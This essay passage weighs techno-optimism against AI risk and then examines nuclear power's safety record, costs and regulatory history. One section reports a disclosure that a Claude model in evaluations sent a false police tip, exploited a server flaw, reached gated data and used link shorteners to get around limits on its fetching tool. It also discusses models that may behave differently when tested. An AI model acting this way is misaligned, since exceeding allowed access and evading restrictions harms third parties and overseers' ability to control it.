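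Even if the whole argument is right, other technologies remain a useful guide to AI systems that people can still correct. Those systems include most of the hospital and office software that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### The actions Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on October 7, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

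Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behavior. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got at data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

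Anthropic wrote that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. An optimist can see this as the trial and error Marks hoped for, since the faults appeared while little was at stake and the company could respond easily.

A year earlier, in an interview with Greenberg (2025) titled *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares explained why he takes little comfort from such cases. He said that good behavior fits two theories equally well. The model may care about the right things, or it may have strange drives that happen to produce the right behavior in training. Only cases where the theories make different predictions can show which is right, and he thinks the odd cases favor strange drives. On his view, a single trick with a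 link shortener may be stronger evidence about the model's drives than thousands of tasks that Claude completed as intended.

The false tip is weak evidence for his theory, because a model told to invent tasks and perform them on random websites is likely to fill in forms. The workarounds are better evidence, because Claude found ways past restrictions, and that kind of behavior would make a more capable system hard to contain. But a drive to finish tasks is fairly ordinary, and training may be able to teach a model to stop when it meets a restriction.

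The delay is worrying on either reading. The unreported tip did little harm, but a system that could break into a bank could do a lot in 81 days. Soares also warns that retraining may only hide a problem. If the next Claude model breaks fewer restrictions, Anthropic will still have to find out whether the model's aims have changed or it has just become better at telling when someone is testing it.

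### Building the defenses first

People who like technology but fear AI can support policies short of stopping AI altogether. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The order of inventions can matter more than the overall pace. For example, a tool for designing viruses is less dangerous to a country that can already make a new vaccine in a month than to one that gets the tool before it has that ability.

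Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published *My Techno-Optimism* in 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thinks AI deserves special care. He calls his position "d/acc," or defensive accelerationism, though he says the "d" can also stand for decentralized, democratic or differential. Buterin wants people to develop defenses such as cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways to check information. He argues that freedom lasts longer where defending is easier than attacking, as it was in the mountains of Switzerland.

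Defenses that many people can own have an advantage over most proposals to restrict AI, because they don't require everyone to trust a central authority. But a physical defense such as an air filter would not stop a superintelligence from stealing money from a bank account. In January 2025 Buterin considered a stronger backup that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies to keep running. This would give a few institutions a great deal of power, even if they could use it only to stop all the chips at once.

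Deciding which technologies are protective is also difficult. The mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them completely. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Evo 2, a biological AI model trained on the DNA of about 128,000 organisms and viruses. Its makers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model is very bad at designing them. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks users could easily remove this safeguard with further training. Researchers developing gene therapies have a legitimate reason to remove it.

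### Wise optimism and techno-humanism

Nielsen wrote a popular online book about neural networks and attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but then gave up working on AI because he feared where it would lead. He still calls himself an optimist. He compares foolish optimists to a cancer patient who thinks positively and ignores the diagnosis, and wise optimists to one who accepts it and looks for a treatment. He calls his approach "coceleration," which means accelerating safety along with technical ability.

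Nielsen argues that companies will supply some AI safety by themselves, because customers don't want a chatbot that insults them. Companies have much less reason to prevent harms that are slow, hard to trace or spread over everyone. Training models to follow instructions won't prevent those harms either, since the models would also follow a terrorist's instructions. Nielsen compares the problem to fire safety. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on measures that include safer materials and inspections, rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down a house. He admits that nobody has a comparable program for AI, so for now his optimism rests mostly on a plan to look for one.

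Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, thinks techno-optimism was right for almost all of history. He shares Andreessen's anger about delay, and cites a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in trials. War, factory farming and engineered viruses trouble him, but they would not have changed his mind on their own. AI changed it because he thinks it undermines the reason for trusting progress. Better tools usually help because free people tend to use them to push the world toward what they value. If AI systems make more and more of the decisions, the world will move toward whatever those systems value.

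Ngo borrows the name "techno-humanism" for his alternative, which is to use science to understand human values, artificial minds and institutions before giving AI much power. He thinks AI will probably turn out well. The weak point of his plan is timing, since philosophers have argued about human values for more than 2,000 years without settling the matter, and companies are developing AI in the meantime.

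Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, also uses the term "techno-humanist," but he is closer to Andreessen. He regards safety as a part of progress that people achieve through better engineering, testing and laws. Preventing city fires is as much a form of progress as installing electric light. This is a useful correction to both sides, because an engineer who delays a product to fix it isn't opposing progress. Most of the safety people have achieved so far, though, came after accidents, and if Yudkowsky is right, AI developers will have to achieve it beforehand.

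### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. So far nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this more to luck than to care. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce. If physics had allowed anyone to make an atomic bomb from sand in a microwave oven, civilization might not have survived the discovery.

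Scientists can also misjudge the danger of what they have invented. American physicists calculated in 1946 that a thermonuclear explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire, and they were right. In 1954 they expected the bomb in the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

The hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce technologies that make devastation extremely likely unless the world is much better governed than it is now. The danger depends heavily on how many people could use such a technology. If one person in a million would choose to destroy civilization and all 8 billion people had the means, there would be 8,000 potential attackers. If only 1,000 people had the means, there would probably be none.

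Bostrom considers stronger global government and a system of preventive policing that he calls a "high-tech panopticon." Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would analyze the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be building a weapon. He does not recommend building the system now, and he acknowledges that it could lead to oppression.

The remedy would have to work almost perfectly, because stopping 99.9 percent of the 8,000 attackers would still let eight succeed. If it went wrong, there might also be no second attempt, since a government that watches everyone could prevent anyone from removing it. A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so someone who accepts the argument about AI has the same reason to fear the panopticon.

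Nielsen agrees that some surveillance is necessary, but he wants limits that don't depend on trusting the people in charge. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could use encryption to screen for dangerous sequences without reading its customers' designs. He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether the hypothesis is true. Controlling a few rare materials or machines may be enough to prevent many threats, and would not intrude on most people's private lives.

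### Amodei's hopeful and worried essays

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written a long essay about each half of this position. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter." He expects it to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which could bring cures for most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. He doesn't think intelligence can remove every obstacle, because experiments take time and people can refuse to adopt the results.

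In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei asks what a national security adviser would think if a "country of geniuses" made up of AI systems suddenly appeared. The systems might turn against people, help a terrorist make a biological weapon or help a dictator seize power. Even if they did none of these things, they could put many people out of work.

The essays are consistent, because Amodei expects the same abilities to produce both the cures and the weapons. He had already written in 2024 that the risks were the only obstacle to a good future. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely disaster is, and denies that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He also argues that nobody could stop AI development altogether, because other companies or countries would continue it. That argument is convenient for the head of an AI company, and all his competitors can make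 it too. He has since written in favor of slowing development, however.

The hopeful forecast also makes the worried one harder to rebut. If biologists made 50 years' worth of discoveries in five, some would show how to make viruses more dangerous. AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but installing it in every school would take much longer.

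## Nuclear power: how dangerous it was and why building stopped

Andreessen wants to speed AI up and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both think people were wrong to turn away from nuclear power. Optimists claim that nuclear power was far safer than the coal and gas people burned instead, and that fear and overregulation stopped companies from building it. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second is only partly true, because builders also became less productive, demand for electricity slowed and gas became a cheap alternative.

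### Early promises

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter." Historians still disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, which has yet to supply a power grid. Many engineers at the time hoped only that nuclear power would eventually cost about as much as coal power. Cheap uranium could never have made it almost free, because utilities would still have had to pay for the plants. Construction accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by the American think tank IFP.

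The commission also wanted to use nuclear bombs for construction. Under Project Plowshare, which began in 1957, American scientists proposed to blast out harbors and canals and to free natural gas from rock. A 104-kiloton test in Nevada in 1962 dug a crater about 390 meters wide and spread radioactive dust over several states. The commission dropped a plan for a harbor in Alaska after Inupiat villagers and biologists objected. Later explosions under New Mexico and Colorado released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody could sell it. The program ended in 1977 after 27 tests. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 such explosions, a few of them to put out burning gas wells. Plowshare's opponents were right about its dangers, so resistance to nuclear technology was sometimes justified.

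### Deaths from each source of electricity

Researchers usually compare the safety of energy sources by the number of deaths each causes per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity it produces. One terawatt-hour can supply about 95,000 American homes for a year. Researchers count deaths from accidents, such as mine explosions, dam failures and reactor meltdowns. For fuels that people burn, they also estimate deaths from air pollution. They measure what a power plant emits, model where the wind carries it, and estimate how many people breathe it. They then apply the rise in death rates that epidemiologists have found in polluted places.

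The research website Our World in Data has combined several such studies:

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Jacobin's *For and Against Climate Progress in the Atomic Garden* (2024), which urges the left to reconsider nuclear power, ranks the bottom three in the same order, but the gaps between them are too small to matter. The coal figure comes from European power plants, and pollution from plants with poor filters causes more deaths. Most of the hydropower deaths come from the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China.

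The nuclear figure also depends on a few disasters. Our World in Data counts 433 deaths from the 1986 accident at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and 2,314 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, nearly all of the latter from the stress of evacuation. It divides them by all the nuclear electricity that the world produced from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) deaths ÷ 96,876 TWh ≈ 0.03 deaths per TWh

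The table does not include the risk that a civilian nuclear program helps a country build a bomb, and nobody knows how to express that risk in deaths per TWh.

### The disputed toll of Chernobyl

Some of the deaths at Chernobyl are certain. Two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 firefighters and plant staff died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who drank contaminated milk as children later developed thyroid cancer, which doctors can usually treat. The dispute is about how many deaths radiation caused among the millions of people who received small doses.

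Most estimates of cancer deaths from radiation rest on the linear no-threshold assumption, which is that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, even at the smallest doses. A common figure is a 5 percent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If 1,000 people each receive one sievert, the assumption predicts 50 deaths. It also predicts 50 deaths if a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert, which is only about a third of what an American gets from natural sources every year.

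Estimates of the final toll therefore depend heavily on how many people the researchers include:

- In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people.
- In 2006 the World Health Organization raised this to about 9,000 by adding less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.
- The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, who included the whole of Europe, expected about 16,000 cancer deaths by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000.
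- Greenpeace put fatal cancers at about 93,000.
- A book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two coauthors blamed the accident for 985,000 deaths by 2004. Other scientists rejected its methods, which attributed very different kinds of illness to radiation.

Counting deaths cannot settle this, because about a quarter of those 600,000 people, or 150,000, would die of cancer anyway. Another 4,000 deaths would be an increase of less than 3 percent, which a small change in smoking habits could hide.

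The straight-line assumption is also uncertain, which makes it unreliable for estimating deaths, though it is still a sensible basis for safety rules. Among survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, the extra cancers are clear at doses above about a tenth of a sievert but hard to detect below that. Critics point out that cells repair damage to their DNA, so a small dose spread over years may do much less harm than the assumption predicts. The United Nations committee on radiation advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to forecast deaths. But a 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that deaths from solid cancers rose with dose even at low levels.

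The comparison with coal can survive this uncertainty. Keeping the Fukushima figure fixed and changing only the toll of Chernobyl gives the following:

| Deaths assumed at Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 93,000 | 0.98 |
| 985,000 | 10.2 |

Even with the most extreme estimate, nuclear power has caused less than half as many deaths per TWh as coal. It has also caused fewer than gas, unless that estimate is right. The fairest figure to compare with coal is probably 0.19 deaths per TWh, because coal deaths are also estimated statistically, without identifying the people killed by a particular plant's smoke. At 0.19, nuclear power is more dangerous than wind or solar power, but coal causes about 130 times as many deaths per TWh as nuclear.

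### What it cost to give up nuclear power

If coal is that much worse, closing a reactor can cause deaths. Germany is the best-studied case. In 2011, after Fukushima, the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors, totaling 8.4 gigawatts, and two more had closed by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to train a model that predicts how much each power plant produces. They ran it with and without the closures and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

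They estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. Their summary, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, puts those deaths at 1,100 a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that the eight reactors would have run at 85 percent of capacity and that coal replaced all of their output:

8.4 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.85 ≈ 62.5 TWh a year

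62.5 TWh × 24.6 deaths per TWh ≈ 1,540 deaths a year

The true figure should be lower, since gas and imported power filled part of the gap. By the same method, keeping the reactors open would have caused about 12 deaths a year, at 0.19 deaths per TWh. According to the blogger Scott Grout, a study co-authored by the climate scientist James Hansen credits nuclear power with saving about 1.8 million lives worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels.

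The cost in money is less certain than the direction of the effect. Seventy percent of the $12 billion estimate comes from 1,100 deaths valued at more than $7 million each, so a lower value per life would shrink the total. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the published version of the study. They still concluded that the closures' benefits, mainly a lower risk of accidents and less waste, were smaller than the costs. Their model also assumes that the closures did not affect the growth of wind and solar power. If the closures encouraged Germans to build more of both, they cost less than the study estimated.

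Shutting down reactors can also cause deaths by raising electricity prices, as it did in Japan. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, all of the country's reactors had stopped. Utilities imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 percent. Some regions had relied on nuclear power for 44 percent of their electricity and others for none, so prices rose by different amounts at different times. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) used these differences to compare deaths in 21 cities at similar temperatures but different prices. Where prices had risen more, people used less electricity in winter, and more of them died in very cold weather.

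The three economists attribute at least 1,280 deaths in those cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28 percent of Japan's population, so the same rate across the country would mean more than 4,500 deaths. Their research brief, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compares this with the toll of the accident, a projected 130 deaths from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. Officials have since raised the count of evacuation deaths to more than 2,300, which narrows the gap. The national figure also depends on people in small towns heating their homes and responding to prices as people in big cities do. The government could have prevented some of these deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by helping old people pay their heating bills.

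The largest and least reliable estimate comes from a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) compared how quickly 34 countries added reactors before and after Chernobyl. Each country added about 0.3 fewer a year afterward, which comes to 389 fewer reactors over 38 years. Using satellite measurements of pollution near nuclear plants, they estimated that each new plant saves about 816,000 years of life, which makes the worldwide loss 318 million years of life.

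They rightly warn against taking this number literally. They assume that growth would have continued at its old pace for decades, but in the United States no company began building a reactor between the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and 2009. The number of American reactors kept rising until Chernobyl only because companies were finishing the ones they had already started. The satellite estimate is also for a whole power station, which may have several reactors, while the 389 figure is for individual reactors. A more convincing result is that democracies built fewer reactors after Chernobyl and kept old ones running longer. Newer designs are safer, so the fear of another accident may have left people living near more dangerous reactors.

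### Three countries and their costs

So the optimists' claim about safety holds up well. Any explanation of why companies stopped building such a safe source of power has to start with its cost. Economists usually compare "overnight" costs, which are what a reactor would cost if it could be built in one night, with no interest to pay. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) uses that data to compare national programs. The costs here are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

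| | United States | France | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight cost | From about $1,000 in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 after Three Mile Island | Modest rises within a design, bigger ones when the design changed | From about $3,500 in 1972 to $1,690 in 1997, then up to $2,061 |
| Time to build | From 40–60 months to 150–200 months by the late 1970s | 65–90 months for the main early series | About 50–58 months, later 72–79 |
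| Who built them | Many utilities, using four competing suppliers | One national utility | One state-owned utility, repeating a standard design |

Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nothing about nuclear technology makes its costs rise. Pielke goes further and calls the rise in American costs a policy choice. France and South Korea each had one organization that built a series of similar reactors and learned from each one, whereas many American plants were nearly one of a kind.

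Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, hide much of the problem. Suppose a utility spends $6 billion on a reactor in equal yearly amounts and borrows at 8 percent. It owes about $7 billion when the reactor opens if the work takes five years, and about $9.5 billion if it takes 12. The French figures also leave out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and South Korea's come from the utility and have not been independently audited. Koomey and his coauthors add that South Korea is the only one of the seven countries whose costs fell in the modern era.

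In 2012, investigators found that South Korean suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and the scandal delayed several plants. Some of the country's low costs may therefore have come from skipping checks that other countries paid for. But skipped checks are unlikely to explain all of a fivefold difference in cost, so the comparison still suggests that the United States could have built reactors much more cheaply.

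### How much regulation added

The number of official U.S. guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many of the new requirements applied to plants that were already half built, so workers sometimes had to tear out finished pipes or concrete and start again. In 1971 a court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland forced regulators to review environmental effects more thoroughly, which affected 88 reactors at various stages. According to a 1980 study cited by IFP, new regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

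At the median, reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later cost 2.8 times as much as those finished before it. Pielke attributes this to rules that changed in the middle of a project. Rule changes surely explain some of the increase, but slow and badly managed projects were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so the later group would have looked worse even without new rules. One reactor from that group, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. The Cato Institute reports that costs had already risen 190 percent among reactors started after 1967 and finished before the accident.

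Critics of regulation often single out ALARA, the rule that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," even when it is already below the legal limit. The rule follows from the linear no-threshold assumption, which implies that any reduction in dose reduces harm. Critics say the rule has no natural stopping point, because if nuclear power becomes cheaper than its rivals, regulators can decide that operators can reasonably afford more protection, and the added cost erases the advantage.

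In principle, there is a limit to what ALARA requires plants to spend. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance values each hundredth of a sievert of avoided exposure, summed over everyone affected, at $5,200. At a 5 percent risk of death per sievert, that is about $10 million per death prevented, close to the figure other American agencies use. Inspectors may demand more in practice. But no source discussed here, including Lovering and colleagues, has measured what ALARA itself cost, and the best-documented burdens have little to do with radiation doses. One is paperwork, such as the records kept at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where workers logged the exact location of every foot of safety-related wire, the reel it came from and the names of the crew. IFP cites an estimate that quality control makes up 41 percent of the cost of structural steel in a nuclear plant, though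 it is often the same steel that other builders use.

Some of the new rules were necessary. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault, and they had not planned for tornadoes either. Experts had thought a meltdown extremely unlikely, but one happened at Three Mile Island when the industry had been running reactors for only a short time. A reactor that cost $1,000 per kilowatt in 1968 was cheap partly because nobody had thought of everything that could go wrong.

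### Why work slowed down on the sites

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate regulation from other causes of rising costs. They first found that American builders did not get better with practice. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a new plant more than doubled. Newer, more complicated designs do not fully explain the increase, since the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four designs that American companies built most.

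The team then divided the cost of one type of plant into 61 parts and tracked them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. Both sides can cite this figure, because new rules and poor site organization can each require more engineers and inspectors. A survey from that period found that laborers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, largely because they were waiting for materials or tools, or because another crew was in the way.

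Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff interrupting the work and another 30 percent to research and design changes. The rest came mostly from declining performance on the site. The rate at which crews installed concrete fell by half between 1976 and 1987. Productivity fell five to six times as fast in nuclear construction as in ordinary construction.

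The 30 percent applies to a single building over four decades, and that building's direct costs are only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant. IFP misreads it as the least that regulation added to the cost of plants from 1976 to 1988. It also doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because some of the design changes, including a steel shell five times as thick as the old one, were made partly for safety, and constant changes to the rules may have lowered workers' morale. The study is good evidence that regulation was not the only cause of the increase, but it can't be used to work out regulation's share.

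Opponents of nuclear power also added to its cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) shows that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High local wages are an unlikely explanation, because they would have raised the cost of coal plants too. On Long Island, a utility finished the Shoreham plant in the 1980s but never ran it commercially, because state and local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan.

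Some opponents of nuclear power had motives other than safety. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of Parliament whose campaigns were supported by miners' unions began to give more speeches against it, but no more speeches about health in general. These findings fit the view that coal and oil interests took advantage of the public's fear. They don't show how many reactors the lobbying stopped, and the American companies may have given money to politicians who already agreed with them.

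### Slower demand and cheaper gas

Utilities build power plants when they expect to sell more electricity. Until the early 1970s, American demand grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities found that they had ordered far too many plants. Koomey and his coauthors note that 40 percent of the cancellations of American nuclear projects came before Three Mile Island, so the accident and the rules that followed cannot explain those cancellations.

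France is a good test because its government supported nuclear power and its costs were much steadier. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation*, by the pseudonymous writer transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), points out that French reactors ran at an average of only 61 percent of capacity in 1988. France had more reactors than it could use, so it had little reason to build more. The pattern was worldwide. IIIEE, an environmental research institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes a study of the 70 largest countries, which found that nearly every rich or large country with fast-growing demand started to use nuclear power between the 1960s and the 1980s, except those with very large supplies of fossil fuel. By the 1990s, no such countries were left to start.

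Gas plants also became a safer investment. A company can build one in about two years, and most of its costs are for fuel. If demand is lower than expected, the company buys less gas. The owner of a half-built reactor can't cut costs this way. In Washington State, the estimated cost of a group of reactors rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion, and in the 1980s the utility building them canceled most of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. In the 2000s, American utilities planned a new wave of reactors, but the financial crisis stopped the growth in demand and fracking made gas cheap. Regulators eventually licensed 14 reactors, but companies finished only two.

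These causes made one another worse. A rule that adds five years to construction also adds five years of interest and more time for demand to fall or gas to get cheaper. Once companies stop building, experienced welders and engineers retire, so the next reactor costs more. Because the causes interact, nobody can say what share of the decline each one caused. Regulation made American reactors much more expensive than they had to be, but slow demand would probably have ended the 1970s boom even under better rules.

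### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Demand has started to grow again, partly because of AI. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. The owner plans to restart it. In 2025 Google made a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, and federal regulators cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to operate again. Amazon and Google are also investing in small reactors to power data centers, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

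Microsoft signed its agreement eight months before the government moved to change the rules, which supports the view that weak demand had been a large part of the problem. Restarts provide less evidence about construction costs, because others paid to build those plants decades ago.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The order sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and requires the commission to reconsider both the linear no-threshold assumption and ALARA. It gave the commission until November 2026 to finish the new rules. A related aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

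Faster licenses will remove only some of the delay. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the two reactors finished in the latest wave, got their license in 2012 but opened in 2023 and 2024. They cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. Regulators bear some of the blame. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of its reactor design, they required it to strengthen the containment building against aircraft. But Pielke also lists parts that failed their tests, modules that arrived late and incomplete, engineering that was unfinished when work began, and a workforce that had not built a reactor in 30 years. France, which has its own regulators, has had similar trouble. Its Flamanville 3 reactor joined the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late. The French government now wants six more reactors.

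Most of the building is in Asia. China accounts for half of the reactors recently connected to grids worldwide, according to the consultancy McKinsey. In 2025 its reactors produced 488 TWh, or 62 percent as much as American ones, and Pielke thinks China may overtake the United States within a decade. Its newest reactors reportedly cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, compared with about $7,700 at Vogtle in 2010 dollars. Lower wages and Chinese-made parts, which cost about half as much as imports, explain part of the difference. Chinese companies have also kept building reactors, so their crews have had practice.

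There was some sign of the same effect in Georgia, where Vogtle 4 cost less than Vogtle 3. The US Department of Energy estimates that bringing costs down much further would take orders for at least five to ten identical reactors. If companies place those orders and the reactors are cheaper, it will be hard to tell how much of the saving came from the new rules and how much from practice.

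## What nuclear history can teach about AI

People who argue about AI draw at least four lessons from nuclear history. Accelerationists point to the power plants that companies stopped building. David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the fall of 2026, points to how operators run existing plants. People who want an international agency for AI have nuclear weapons in mind. Some American officials want to repeat the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

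Each lesson holds only if AI resembles nuclear technology in a particular way.

| What happened | Conclusion about AI | What has to be alike |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation brought the building of nuclear plants to a halt | Governments should leave AI alone | The danger is small, and rules are the main thing that could stop the industry |
| Nuclear plants have several layers of safeguards | AI companies should have them too | Engineers know how the system can fail, and no single failure defeats every layer |
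| Nuclear weapons needed international control | AI needs it too | Inspectors can find what a dangerous project requires, and rival governments fear the same outcome |
| The United States raced to build the bomb and won | It should race to build advanced AI | The race has a finish line, and the winner keeps its lead long enough to matter |

### Forty-three studies of one history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) covers 43 English-language works that mainly concern AI and explicitly draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. Hatz, a peace researcher, found them by searching academic databases and the web, then following up the reference lists of the works she found. Some study the early years of a new technology, and others study rivalry between states, international agreements or domestic safety rules.

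Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful, though critics often object that the two are too different. The comparison supplies concepts such as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," which is modeled on nuclear deterrence and in which states don't try to dominate through superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage their data centers. People can also learn from nuclear policies that failed. The history makes radical proposals easier to discuss too, because governments once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body.

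Her selection favors this conclusion. She left out works that made no recommendations about AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, so an essay that simply rejected the comparison was unlikely to qualify.

A deeper problem, which several of the works acknowledge, is that there has been only one nuclear age. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence and treaties may deserve the credit, but so may luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, 80 years without one would still have been quite likely:

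0.99^80 ≈ 45 percent

If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 45 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would be 92 percent. The peaceful record is therefore compatible with both levels of risk, although one is ten times the other. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that five American missiles were on their way, and correctly judged it a false alarm. If a different officer had been on duty that night, people might now draw very different lessons from nuclear history.

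### Rules that stall an industry

Andreessen blames precaution for stopping nuclear power and wants governments not to repeat this with AI. But the evidence that nuclear power is safe comes from decades of running reactors, and nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI models. Most of those reactors also ran under strict rules, so their record can't show how safe they would have been without those rules.

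Regulation was also only one cause of the stall, along with slow demand and cheap gas. Demand for AI is strong enough that companies are buying electricity from old reactors to meet it, so a rule would have to be very expensive to stop them by itself.

Another explanation is that the nuclear industry lost the public's trust. An essay quoted by the technology blogger Gruber (2026) argues that the industry talked over the public for two decades and had no goodwill left when the accidents came. In 1976 the nuclear pioneer Alvin Weinberg called public acceptance "the question that we missed rather badly." Distrust after Three Mile Island can't explain the many cancellations before it. Still, an AI company that wants to avoid the same fate has reason to worry about its own conduct as well as regulators.

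In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that if people did stop advanced AI, society would be more likely to muddle along than to end in death or dystopia. He draws on the history of nuclear power. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept adding rules until new plants were not worth building. Other industries kept growing, though someone told in 1978 about the coming stall might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger considers a similar future plausible for AI.

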